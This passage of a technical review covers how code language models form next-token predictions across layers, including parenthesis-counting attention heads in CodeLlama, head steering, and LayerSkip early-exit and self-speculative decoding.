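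Attention and the feed-forward sublayers oppose each other most clearly in prompts that use `str` and need two closing parentheses. Attention increases the lead of `))` over `)` most at layers 27 and 30. The feed-forward sublayers increase it most at layers 22 and 27, but strongly reduce it at layers 28 and 30. The pattern is similar whether the line has two or six opening parentheses.

In the next example, also invented, such contributions make the lead of `))` shrink and then recover. The lead is 0.4 before layer 27.

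| Layer | Attention adds | Feed-forward adds | Lead after the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 28 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| 29 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.6 |

`))` ranks first throughout, but its lead over `)` almost halves at layer 28. An exit rule that required a lead of at least 2 would allow an exit after layer 27 but not after layer 28. If the feed-forward sublayer at layer 28 subtracted 3.0 instead of 1.2, the lead would be −0.4 after layer 28, −0.2 after layer 29 and 0.8 after layer 30. The top token would then change from `))` to `)` and back, so agreement with the final prediction would be non-monotonic because of the updates themselves, not a poor readout.

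The negative contributions at layers 28 and 30 usually seem to reduce the top token's lead without displacing it. In at least half of the two-parenthesis prompts, `))` stayed first from layer 25 onwards, so a plot of top tokens would not show this effect.

Miller and colleagues don't explain why the feed-forward sublayers lower the correct answer's score. Components with this effect also appear in tasks other than code, so the cause may have little to do with parentheses.

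With `list` or `set`, or with six nested calls, the lead of `))` begins to build around layer 18, whereas in the simplest `str` prompts the middle layers matter less. They suggest that the middle-to-late layers play a larger role when the prompt is harder. But a line with six opening parentheses that needs only two more closing ones must already contain four closing parentheses, and the simplest prompt, `print(str(1`, contains none. The closing parentheses already in the prompt might make the model more likely to predict more of them, however difficult the count is. Prompts with equally deep nesting but different numbers of parentheses already closed would help separate the two explanations.

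### Heads L30H0 and L27H24

Two attention heads, head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0) and head 24 in layer 27 (L27H24), account for much of the lead when two parentheses are missing. Miller and colleagues plotted each head's attention from the last position. Both heads attend mainly to the name of the innermost function whose parentheses are still open.

In a chain of nested calls, the number of missing parentheses equals the depth of the innermost open call, which is three in `print(str(str(12`. If earlier layers have stored that depth at the position of the last `str`, a head attending to that position can simply copy it. Miller and colleagues do not test whether the depth is stored there, and an attention plot shows where a head takes information from but not what the information is.

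L30H0 promotes the right number of parentheses in all three groups, while L27H24 always promotes `))`. L27H24 therefore promotes the correct token when two parentheses are missing but the wrong one when three are. Miller and colleagues call this "incorrect knowledge association", meaning that the head finds the right context but connects it with the wrong token.

The explanation is incomplete for four missing parentheses. In that group, `))))` is compared with `)))`, so a head that raised only `))` would not change the difference between them. L27H24 nevertheless contributes negatively there, so it must also raise `)))` more than `))))`. It may raise short runs of parentheses in general, and `))` most of all.

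Miller and colleagues only projected the heads' outputs onto the vocabulary. They didn't test whether removing L30H0 lowers accuracy or whether removing L27H24 raises it, and they leave the suppression of heads like L27H24 to future work. Projection also doesn't measure the contribution of earlier heads that supply L30H0 with its information, because that contribution reaches the output through L30H0.

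Projection can be a poor guide to what happens when someone does intervene. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* (2026) studies how Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, predicts the Python keywords `break` and `continue`. The researchers ranked attention heads by their projected contributions, and then patched the top five, which means that they replaced the heads' outputs in one prompt with their outputs from another. They ran the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and measured how much of the gap between the two logit differences the patch recovered:

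$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For `break`, the five heads recovered 25.4% of the gap over 100 pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.3% to 34.1%. For `continue`, the recovery was indistinguishable from zero, and the small movement came from changes in the score of `break`. The same ranking method found heads with a real effect for `break` and almost none for `continue`, so L30H0 and L27H24 may or may not have a real effect.

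### Seven models and a simpler test

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by the same group and one more colleague. It tested seven models, including CodeLlama-7B and Llama 2 7B, the general language model that Meta trained further to make CodeLlama. Every prompt used the same template, with `print` and zero to three nested calls of `str`, followed by a three-digit number, and ended before any parenthesis was closed, as in `print(str(str(454`.

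| Model | One missing | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

CodeLlama's 87% on four parentheses is well below its perfect score on Miller and colleagues' 28 prompts, so the perfect score depended on the choice of prompts. Its 98% on three parentheses supports the idea that the earlier failures came from long lines. Many scores are near 0% or 100% partly because the template changes only the number to print within a column, so a model that fails on one number will tend to fail on most of the others.

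Rai and colleagues projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and counted the head as correct if the right token scored at least as high as the other three parenthesis tokens. In CodeLlama, 34 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate for at least one number of parentheses. Only L30H0 reached that level for all four numbers, with an accuracy close to 100%.

They point out that this one head does better than the whole model, which averages 96%. The comparison favors the head, because it chooses among only four tokens, while the model must rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary. The result still suggests that the model's errors don't come from a missing count.

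The results for Llama 2 include heads with the same numbers. In that model, L27H24 is accurate only for two parentheses, as Miller and colleagues describe it in CodeLlama, and L30H0 is accurate for two and three. L30H0 may therefore have learned the remaining cases during the extra training on code, which also raised the model's accuracy on four parentheses from 1% to 87%, but the tendency to promote `))` probably predates that training.

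### Why feed-forward neurons promote the wrong tokens too

The follow-up also gives a reason to expect mixed signals from the feed-forward sublayers. A neuron here is one key-value pair of a feed-forward sublayer. With value vector $v$ and coefficient $m$, its contribution to the score of token $k$ is

$$m\,(v\cdot u_k)$$

Only $m$ depends on the input. The neuron ranks the four parenthesis tokens in a fixed order when $m$ is positive and in the reverse order when $m$ is negative. Barring ties, only the first or last token in that fixed order can rank highest, so one neuron can rank the correct token highest in at most two of the four cases.

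Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7B can promote either one or four closing parentheses, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Its vector ranks `)` near the bottom of the vocabulary and both `)))` and `))))` near the top. When one parenthesis is missing, the neuron's average coefficient is −1.04, which promotes `)`. When four are missing, the average is 1.29, which promotes `))))` but necessarily promotes `)))` too. Rai and colleagues call this unwanted promotion of similar tokens "noisy promotion".

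A component counted as promoting a token if it gave that token at least half of its highest score. Some components had high recall, meaning they promoted the right token in most cases where it was needed. None had high precision, because they also promoted the same token in many cases where it was wrong.

Noisy promotion could well produce the negative feed-forward contributions at layers 28 and 30, because a sublayer that raises `)` and `))` together will often raise the wrong one more. Testing this would require splitting the updates at those two layers into each neuron's contribution and checking whether a few neurons account for the negative total.

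### Making the reliable heads stronger

Rai and colleagues then intervened with a method called RASteer, which multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0 before adding them to the residual stream. It ranks heads first by how many of the four cases they handle accurately, then by a combined score for precision and recall. It scales the same heads in the same way at every position, regardless of how many parentheses are missing. They ranked the heads on 350 training prompts for each case, chose the factor on 150 more, and tested the result on another 150.

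The effects were large:

- In CodeLlama, strengthening the top five heads was enough for an accuracy of about 100% on four parentheses.
- In GPT-2 XL, five heads raised accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%, and ten did about the same for four.
- With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% in all cases except GPT-2 Small, which still failed on four parentheses for reasons that Rai and colleagues couldn't identify.
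- Strengthening 60 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL had no effect on three parentheses.

The heads that RASteer selects can therefore produce the right answer when their outputs are given more weight, which no projection could have shown. Rai and colleagues also tried ranking heads by activation patching, which includes heads that affect the output only through other components. This ranking worked about as well as RASteer in the models with over a billion parameters, but not in the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five heads with only indirect effects to RASteer's top ten reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

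For CodeLlama, the two rankings shared three of their top five heads, and strengthening only those three brought accuracy to about 100%. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought accuracy to about 100%. Because of this redundancy, if removing a head doesn't lower accuracy, the reason may be that other heads do the same job.

Rai and colleagues conclude that errors occur when faulty mechanisms "overshadow" sound ones. The steering results fit this explanation but don't test whether faulty mechanisms cause the errors, because the method strengthens the good heads and leaves the faulty ones unchanged. Suppose the good heads contribute 2.0 to the lead of `))))` over `)))`, and everything else contributes −2.4. The total is −0.4, so the model gets the answer wrong. Multiplying the good heads' contribution by 1.5 raises the total to 0.6 and corrects the error. This would work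 whether the −2.4 came from a few faulty heads like L27H24 or from thousands of small contributions unrelated to counting. A more direct test would be to set L27H24 to zero on the prompts with four missing parentheses that CodeLlama gets wrong.

The method also can't help when no head produces a useful answer to amplify. On simple arithmetic, it raised Pythia's multiplication accuracy from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL's accuracy on addition and subtraction stayed at 0%.

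Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit, and their results on HumanEval suggest that it does. With the top 20 heads strengthened, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, or one fewer problem solved out of 164. Pythia solved one more. Llama 2 improved from 11.58% to 17.07%, or nine problems, although no evidence links that gain to parentheses. If miscounted parentheses often made CodeLlama's programs fail, correcting them should have raised its score. Lines with three nested `str` calls around a number are rare in real code, and the model may seldom make this mistake outside the test.

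## Reversed predictions and training for earlier agreement in Llama models

CodeLlama-7B typically needed 25 layers to settle on two closing parentheses. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, found similar delays when a Llama model wrote an ordinary Python function, so counting may not fully explain the late prediction in CodeLlama-7B. They then changed the training of several Llama models so that the right token would appear in earlier layers.

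### One Python function, token by token

The example uses Llama 1 7B, a general language model from Meta with 32 layers. The model is given the Python function header and docstring from the first HumanEval problem and writes the function body. Elhoushi and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and checked whether each layer's prediction agreed with the token the model itself produced.

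The token `range` ranks first at layer 7, loses first place between layers 22 and 26, then regains it and keeps it. First agreement is therefore at layer 7, and stable agreement comes about 20 layers later. A later exit isn't always safer, since stopping at layer 10 would have produced `range` but stopping at layer 24 would have produced a different token.

The `for` that opens the loop ranks first only at layer 32. It begins a new statement, where the model could also have written `if`, `return` or a variable name. By the time the model has to predict `range`, it has already begun the loop and there are fewer plausible continuations. Elhoushi and colleagues nevertheless consider `for` an easy token, and the low average depth Mekkes reports for keywords and punctuation in PolyCoder might also suggest that it is easy.

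On average, a token in this completion needed 23.45 of the 32 layers. Even a perfect exit rule that required no computation could save only about 26% of the computation. The figure marks each token with the earliest layer that predicted it, so the average probably counts `range` as needing 7 layers. If so, the average number of layers needed for stable agreement is higher.

This is one completion, and Elhoushi and colleagues don't report how often such reversals occur. The delay also varies between tasks. *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding (D³)* (2025) reports that in a word-sorting experiment, about 95% of generated tokens matched the final layer's prediction by roughly 70% of the model's depth. Sorting is probably easier than writing a function because it mostly repeats words from the prompt.

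### Layer dropout and a shared head

LayerSkip's training has two parts. The first is layer dropout, which randomly skips layers during training and skips the later ones more often. With layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$, and $f_l$ standing for everything that layer $l$ adds to the residual stream, the rule is

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+M(p_l)\,f_l(x_l),\qquad p_l=S(t)\,p_{\max}\left(2^{\,l/(L-1)}-1\right)$$

$M(p_l)$ is 0 with probability $p_l$ and 1 otherwise. The factor $S(t)$ stays at 1 when training starts from an existing model, and rises from 0 to 1 over the run when it starts from random weights. With $p_{\max}=0.1$, training never skips the first layer, skips a layer halfway up for about 4% of examples, and skips the last for 10%. The model does better if the earlier layers have already produced a usable prediction, because the later ones may be missing.

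The second part is a loss on the predictions of the middle layers:

$$J=\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\tilde e_l\,J_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(g(x_{l+1}),\,Y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, $Y$ is the real next token, and $J_{\mathrm{CE}}$ penalises a low probability for that token. The weights $\tilde e_l$ add up to 1. Before this scaling, they are

$$e_l=\begin{cases}e_{\text{scale}}\;\dfrac{l(l+1)}{2} & \text{if } l<L-1\\[2ex] L-1+e_{\text{scale}}\;\dfrac{(L-2)(L-1)}{2} & \text{if } l=L-1\end{cases}$$

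For a 32-layer model with $e_{\text{scale}}=1$, the sixteenth layer's prediction has a weight of 120 and the last layer's has a weight of 496. The first layer's prediction has a weight of zero, so it isn't trained directly. Elhoushi and colleagues give later layers more weight because predicting from them is easier.

Computing the loss for every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. The code experiment therefore used a rotation in which each layer's loss was active once every 16 steps.

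Sun and colleagues gave each middle layer of their Java model its own head and left the model frozen. LayerSkip instead trains the layers to work with one shared head. The logit lens uses that same head, so the training directly improves the lens's predictions, and better predictions at layer 16 may come partly from a change in the format of that layer's output.

### Code predictions at the middle layer

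Elhoushi and colleagues continued training existing Llama models with this method and measured perplexity on unseen code from The Stack. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

| Model | Middle layer, original | Middle layer, LayerSkip | Last layer, original | Last layer, LayerSkip |
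| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 968 | 2.99 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.8 | 3.71 | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 295,000 | 3.75 | 2.56 | 2.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 271,000 | 5.76 | 3.34 | 2.95 |

The two Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The original models' middle layers have an even higher perplexity, which means the logit lens often gives the real token far less probability than a uniform guess would. After LayerSkip training, the middle layer's perplexity is fairly close to the last layer's.

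The last layer did no worse on code, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the LayerSkip models had extra training on text that included code (52 billion tokens for the Llama 2 models and 419 billion for Llama 3 8B), and the originals didn't. The extra data might account for the lower last-layer perplexity of the Llama 3 models. Outside code, Llama 3 8B's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 54.2% to 45.0%.

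A fairer test compared two copies of Llama 1 7B, both fine-tuned on 5.2 billion tokens of CodeLlama's training data, but only one with LayerSkip. On two coding tasks, the LayerSkip copy was clearly more accurate at earlier layers and about as accurate at the last layer. Combining dropout with the extra loss gave a big improvement on only one of the two tasks.

When Elhoushi and colleagues made the original Llama 2 7B exit at layer 20 for every token of a coding prompt, it soon produced little but the word "bridge". The LayerSkip version wrote a complete function for adding two lists and a short program that called it, although the function sorted both lists first.

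Ordinary training seems to make it harder to read predictions from the middle layers. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 24-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch three times, each on a different number of tokens. With more training, perplexity on code fell at the last layer but rose drastically at layer 12. The loss on the middle layers prevented this rise, and layer dropout alone reduced it.

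They believe this also explains why predictions read from Llama 3's middle layers are so much worse than those from Llama 2's, since Meta trained Llama 3 on several times as much text. But Llama 3's vocabulary is also about four times as large, so the two families differ in more than the amount of training.

### Drafting with the early layers

Exiting early at every token damages the output even after LayerSkip training. The code-tuned Llama 1 7B scored 0.0513 on HumanEval by ROUGE-2, which measures how many adjacent word pairs the output shares with a reference. The copy trained with LayerSkip scored 0.0035 when it always exited at layer 6.

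Elhoushi and colleagues avoid this loss with self-speculative decoding, which uses the early layers to propose tokens and the rest of the model to check them:

1. The first $E$ layers and the shared head generate $d$ draft tokens, one after another.
2. The remaining $L-E$ layers process all the drafts in parallel and give the full model's token at each position.
3. The program keeps the drafts up to the first mismatch, adds the full model's token at that point, and starts the next round.

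This saves time because a model can check several tokens in parallel faster than it can generate them one at a time. The second step also fills in the attention states that an ordinary early exit leaves out. With greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, the output should match the full model's.

On HumanEval, the method gave these results:

| Model | Draft layers | Drafts per round | Drafts accepted | Speed |
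| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 7B, tuned on code | 6 of 32 | 12 | 45% | 1.82× |
| Llama 2 7B | 8 of 32 | 6 | 67.1% | 1.83× |
| Llama 2 13B | 7 of 40 | 4 | 57.0% | 1.66× |

The program accepts a draft only if it matches the full model's token, so the acceptance rate is related to agreement at layer $E$. But the two aren't equal, because if the third of 12 drafts is wrong, the program also discards all the drafts after it, including any that would have matched.

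Suppose each draft has the same probability $a$ of matching, provided that all the drafts before it in the round matched. The expected share of accepted drafts is then

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}a^k$$

An acceptance rate of 45% with 12 drafts corresponds to $a\approx0.87$. The same calculation gives about 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.79 for Llama 2 13B. The code-tuned model's acceptance rate is therefore low mostly because its drafts are long.

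The measured speed supports reading the rate as the share of all drafts that are accepted. In each round, the code-tuned model runs 6 layers 12 times and the other 26 once, for a total of 98 layer passes. With 5.4 drafts accepted and one token added, each token takes about 15 layer passes, which is consistent with a speed-up of 1.82 once other overhead is included. If each draft had only a 45% chance of matching, a round would yield fewer than two tokens on average, and the method would be slower than the ordinary model.

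The sixth layer of the code-tuned model appears to agree with the thirty-second at nearly nine in ten positions, as long as the preceding text is what the full model would have written. At $a=0.87$, the sixth layer matches fewer than seven tokens on average before its first mismatch. A layer can therefore agree this often and still produce nearly worthless text on its own, because after the first few errors it is continuing a program that the full model would not have written.

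These estimates may be somewhat high for code in general. The models could generate up to 512 tokens per problem, and a function body is often much shorter. If they repeated themselves after finishing the function, the repetition would have been easy to draft.

Acceptance rates were higher at several depths on a narrower task. Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn everyday requests into structured commands, which they converted to JSON. With eight drafts per round, the model accepted 76.0% of drafts from layer 6, 97.6% from layer 12 and 98.9% from layer 18. Training for earlier predictions lowered the share of exactly correct outputs from 85.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.9%.

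### Learning when to stop in GREEN-CODE

LayerSkip exits at a fixed layer and corrects mistakes afterwards. Ilager and colleagues instead trained a small network to choose the exit layer for each token. They used two general models from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) and OPT 2.7B (32 layers), to complete lines of Java and Python.

They first fine-tuned the models with a loss on selected middle layers, using one shared head as in LayerSkip. These exits start at layer 4 and occur at every second layer in the lower half of the model and every fourth in the upper half. Unlike LayerSkip, they gave earlier exits more weight than later ones. The exits in the lower half share 70% of the loss, with the earliest weighted most heavily, and the last layer gets only 10%.

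The network that controls the exits takes the residual stream at the current exit as input and chooses whether to exit or continue. Ilager and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. They based the rewards on first agreement.

| Action | Situation | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exit | The first layer that agrees with the last | 1 |
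| Exit | A later layer that also agrees | Penalty that grows with the number of extra layers |
| Exit | A layer before first agreement | Penalty that grows with the number of missing layers |
| Exit | A layer after first agreement that no longer agrees | Small fixed penalty |
| Continue | Before first agreement | 1 |
| Continue | At or after first agreement | Penalty that grows with the number of extra layers |

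The fourth row is the case of `range` between layers 22 and 26. Ilager and colleagues call it a rare edge case but don't give a count. A low count would suggest that reversals are less common in models with this kind of training. But widely spaced exits can also miss reversals, because a token in the upper half of the model could lose first place and regain it between two exits.

On the Java data, the intermediate prediction first agreed with the final one within the "first 5 layers" for 59% of tokens in Llama and 50% in OPT. The earliest exit is at layer 4, so the phrase could mean layer 4 alone or the first five exits, which reach layer 12. The result is much less remarkable if the phrase means the first five exits.

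The controller exits when the probability it assigns to exiting passes a threshold. For Llama on Java, a threshold of 0.92 saved 23% of the energy and lowered ROUGE-L from about 0.425 to 0.41. A threshold of 0.6 saved more than half the energy but lowered the score to about 0.29. OPT on Python saved about 40%, and its ROUGE-L fell from 0.365 to 0.33. Running the controller used up part of the savings, accounting for 11% to 19% of the energy in the early-exit runs on Python.

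More context made early exit more harmful. With the first 20% of a Java file as Llama's context, a threshold of 0.92 lowered CodeBLEU, a similarity score that also compares syntax and data flow, by 5.3%. With half the file, the loss was 8.9%. This fits Haider and colleagues' finding for CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, where agreement came later for longer prefixes. But a longer context also moves the test to a later part of the file, so the effects of position and length can't be separated here either.

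The fine-tuning itself may have reduced quality somewhat. With all layers running, the original Llama scored slightly higher on Java than the fine-tuned one on every measure except CodeBLEU. Fine-tuning on Java would normally improve the Java code a general model writes, so the training loss applied to the middle layers may have offset that gain. Ilager and colleagues didn't test this by fine-tuning a copy without the extra loss.

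### Do newer models agree later?

Wei and colleagues looked for signs of early agreement in models from Llama 2 to Llama 4 and in several other model families. They compared each layer with the last layer by measuring the cosine similarity of the residual stream, the cosine similarity of the scores for all tokens, and the overlap between the ten highest-ranked tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

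They then combined similarity with the share of layers that an exit would skip:

$$Q_l=\tilde S_l^{\,\alpha}\left(\frac{L-l}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

$\tilde S_l$ is the similarity of the scores at layer $l$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. A model's overall score is the average of $Q_l$ over all layers below the last.

| Family | Scores, from older to newer |
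| --- | --- |
| Llama | Llama 2 7B 0.52, Llama 3 8B 0.46, Llama 4 Scout 0.47 |
| Qwen | Qwen2 7B 0.36, Qwen2.5 7B 0.41, Qwen3 8B 0.51 |
| OpenAI open-weight | GPT-OSS-20B 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit. The Llama scores mostly support this, but the Qwen scores rise with each generation, and GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, has the highest score. The differences seem to depend at least as much on how each company builds and trains its models as on when it released them.

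The scores are also hard to interpret. If the two parts have equal weight and the rescaling turns a similarity of 0 into 0.5, a 32-layer model would score about 0.47 with no similarity between its middle layers and the last, and only 0.67 with perfect similarity at every layer. Llama 3 8B's 0.46 would then be no better than the score for no similarity.

A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that the top token agrees, either. In GPT-OSS-20B, the scores for all tokens resemble the final ones from early on, but the top ten tokens keep changing. Small changes among tokens with similar scores can alter the top ten while barely affecting the cosine similarity.

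Code played a small part in the study. The similarity measurements used 100 prompts from each of four datasets, one of which was HumanEval. Wei and colleagues tested accuracy under early exit only on MMLU and mathematics problems, so their results don't show whether programs generated with early exit would still work.

Their most useful evidence concerns training. In the early published checkpoints of Pythia-12B, similarity rises almost linearly from layer to layer. By the end of training, it stays low through the middle layers and rises mostly near the top. This matches the rise in middle-layer perplexity that Elhoushi and colleagues saw. LayerSkip training has the opposite effect, raising Llama 3 8B's score from 0.46 to 0.54.

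### Frozen models with a fitted readout

Wei and colleagues used each model's own unembedding. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how much difference a trained readout makes. This readout resembles the tuned lens, but Kaplan trained it to predict the token the full model outputs.

Kaplan counted an early token as acceptable if it was in the full model's nucleus, the smallest set of top tokens that together have at least 90% of the probability. This is more lenient than requiring the early token to match the full model's top token, so the acceptance rate is an upper bound on agreement. For example, if the last layer gives `range` a probability of 0.60 and `enumerate` 0.35, an early `enumerate` is acceptable but doesn't match the top token.

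At layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model's own unembedding gave acceptable tokens at no more than 1.4% of positions. Fitted readouts raised this to 61–78%, depending on the type of text. An affine map could therefore recover most of what the logit lens missed at half depth.

How well a readout worked on Python depended heavily on the text used to fit it. A readout fitted to English prose was acceptable at 16.5% of positions, one fitted to code at 62.2%, and one fitted to prose, code and extracted facts at 60.6%. Applying a readout fitted to English to code could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that predictions form much later than they do.

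Kaplan also measured what share of tokens could exit at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B if 90% of the tokens that exited early had to be acceptable. The share was 29.3% for Python functions, 21.8% for English explanations and 96.4% for arithmetic word problems. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that the type of task had only a weak effect. The two results may be compatible, because a mismatch in format could lower similarity by about the same amount in every task and hide differences that a fitted readout reveals.

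Kaplan didn't test the Python functions, so the Python figures don't show that the functions would run correctly. A single wrong token can make a program fail as easily as it can make an arithmetic answer wrong. Qwen2.5-7B solved all 60 arithmetic problems with every layer running, but only 12 with early exits at a confidence threshold of 0.7, although 87.4% of its early tokens were acceptable.

### Recent code models

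Searches of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no measurements of agreement with the final prediction at different depths for Qwen-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder or StarCoder2. Two closely related studies address other questions.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin et al., 2025) trained probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property of the code from a layer's vectors. They identified the type of syntax element most accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately at layer 36. Representations of code with the same meaning were most similar across layers 31 to 43. These results show where this information is easy to extract, but not at which layer the next-token prediction emerges.

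The other study, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), applied the logit lens to CodeLlama 7B while it translated code between programming languages. It sorted the ten most probable tokens at each layer by whether they were English words or keywords of particular programming languages. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because training a readout to match the final prediction may remove the intermediate signal they were looking for. They had the top token at every layer, so they could presumably have computed its agreement with the final prediction.

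### How much of the depth comes from training

Training has a large effect on when the logit lens first shows the final token. LayerSkip reduced Llama 2 7B's middle-layer perplexity on code from 968 to 2.99 without changing the architecture, while ordinary training moved the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the opposite direction. The result that `for` needs all 32 layers therefore applies to Llama 1 7B as Meta trained it, and doesn't show that predicting a `for` requires that much computation.

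It is less clear how much LayerSkip changes what the early layers compute. Kaplan's fitted readouts recovered most of the acceptable tokens at half depth without changing the model. Much of LayerSkip's improvement could likewise come from the middle layers using the last layer's format.

A change of format probably doesn't explain all of the earlier agreement. The LayerSkip versions of the two 7B models seem to agree with their own last layers on almost 90% of HumanEval tokens after only 6 or 8 of 32 layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, Kaplan's readout at layer 16 reached 68.7% across seven kinds of text, under the more lenient criterion. The models and texts differ, so the comparison only suggests that the early layers of the LayerSkip models do more of the computation behind the final prediction.

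Agreement may also rise partly because the last layers change the prediction less often, since layer dropout trains the model to work without them. Final accuracy on code hardly changed, which suggests that the lost corrections mattered little there. The three-point loss on structured commands and the larger loss in mathematics suggest that they mattered more on those tasks.

A direct test would be to fit tuned lenses to the code-tuned Llama 1 7B and its LayerSkip copy, using the same code, and compare agreement at layer 6. If agreement were nearly equal, LayerSkip would mainly have changed the format. If it were still much higher in the LayerSkip copy, it would then be worth checking which model's final predictions had changed and whether they were still correct.

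## What causes early agreement and later dips

When Llama 1 7B wrote a Python loop, `range` ranked first at layer 7, lost first place between layers 22 and 26 and then regained it. PolyCoder's average agreement also rises early, falls and rises again. At least four explanations fit this pattern, and they differ on whether the model has already found the answer in the early layers.

| Explanation | Why an early layer agrees | Why agreement then falls |
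| --- | --- | --- |
| Common tokens | The layer ranks common tokens first, and some final predictions are common tokens | Later layers rank rarer tokens first |
| Mismatched readout | The layer's format happens to suit the readout | A later layer holds the same information in another format |
| Suppression | The layers have already computed the answer | A later sublayer lowers its score |
| Another language | The answer is a word that several languages share | Middle layers promote an equivalent word from another language |

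More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### Guesses of common tokens

The best evidence for the first row comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which covers GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers cut English Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and used the tuned lens to read the top token at every layer. They grouped the tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most common make up 23–25% of the text, the next 90 16–20%, and the next 900 16–21%.

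At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions are among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% at the final layer. A common token is the best guess when little context is available. About 80% of layer 1's predictions from the ten most common tokens change by the final layer, as do nearly all of those from outside the top hundred. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

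Frequency alone probably doesn't explain all of Pythia's early predictions. If 75% of the top tokens at layer 1 are very common and a fifth of those match the final prediction, layer 1 agrees with the final layer at at least about 15% of positions. A readout that gave the same token everywhere would reach 15% only if that token made up 15% of all final predictions, which is nearly half of those in the top-ten group. More likely, layer 1 also uses the current token, which is enough to predict "the" after "of".

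The lens could also produce the pattern by itself, because its translators favour common tokens when a layer gives them little information. The researchers made two checks:

- They compared each token's average probability in the early layers with its average in the final output, and the two matched. But a well-trained translator would give the same match on a layer with no information at all, so this check can't separate a guess in the model from one in the lens.
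- They retrained Pythia's translators while reducing the updates for "the" by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This is better evidence that the layers themselves favour it, although it covers only one token.

In Pythia and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first become the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives take closer to 20 layers. Mekkes found a similar pattern in PolyCoder. The layer also depends on a token's position within an answer. When Pythia correctly recalls a three-token fact, the first token becomes the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The same could be true of a long variable name, with its first token becoming the top prediction in a later layer than the tokens after it.

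The early average for determiners has the same weakness as PolyCoder's early `=`, because it includes only positions where the model's final prediction is a determiner. For English, the replacement rate also accounts for positions where the top token later changes. Most of the very common tokens that rank first at layer 1 are not the final prediction, so exiting there would usually give the wrong token. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for `=` in PolyCoder.

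### Could common tokens explain PolyCoder's early peak?

Common tokens might explain the early peak in the PolyCoder curves in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (Haider, Farooq and colleagues, 2024). This is an inference from English models, and the paper did not test it. Source code has many very common tokens, such as newlines, dots and brackets. If PolyCoder's layers 4 to 6 mostly promote a few of these, the layers' predictions will sometimes match the final output by chance. Agreement would then fall when later layers promote other tokens, even though the model had not reached its final prediction early and then moved away from it.

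The explanation fits the fact that the peak appears in all three languages and at every context length. But CodeGen-Mono has no such peak in Python, where the same tokens are common. Haider and colleagues also decoded the layers without a trained map, and in the English models the untrained logit lens gave mostly rare tokens in the early layers. For the explanation to hold, PolyCoder's early updates would have to promote common tokens in the format of the output, while CodeGen-Mono's would not.

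One could test this by comparing agreement with what token frequency alone would give. Let $g_l(v)$ be the share of positions where layer $l$'s top token is $v$. If someone shuffled that layer's top tokens among the positions, the expected agreement would be

$$B_l=\sum_v g_l(v)\,g_L(v)$$

Suppose a newline is the top prediction at 60% of positions in layer 5 and at 10% in the final layer. Newlines alone would then produce 6% agreement by chance. Chance would explain almost all of a measured agreement of 7%, but if the measured agreement were 20%, layer 5 must be using information about the input.

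A stronger baseline would predict each output token from the current token alone, using a table of the model's most frequent output after each token. Any agreement above that baseline would require context beyond the current token.

### A readout that doesn't fit the layer

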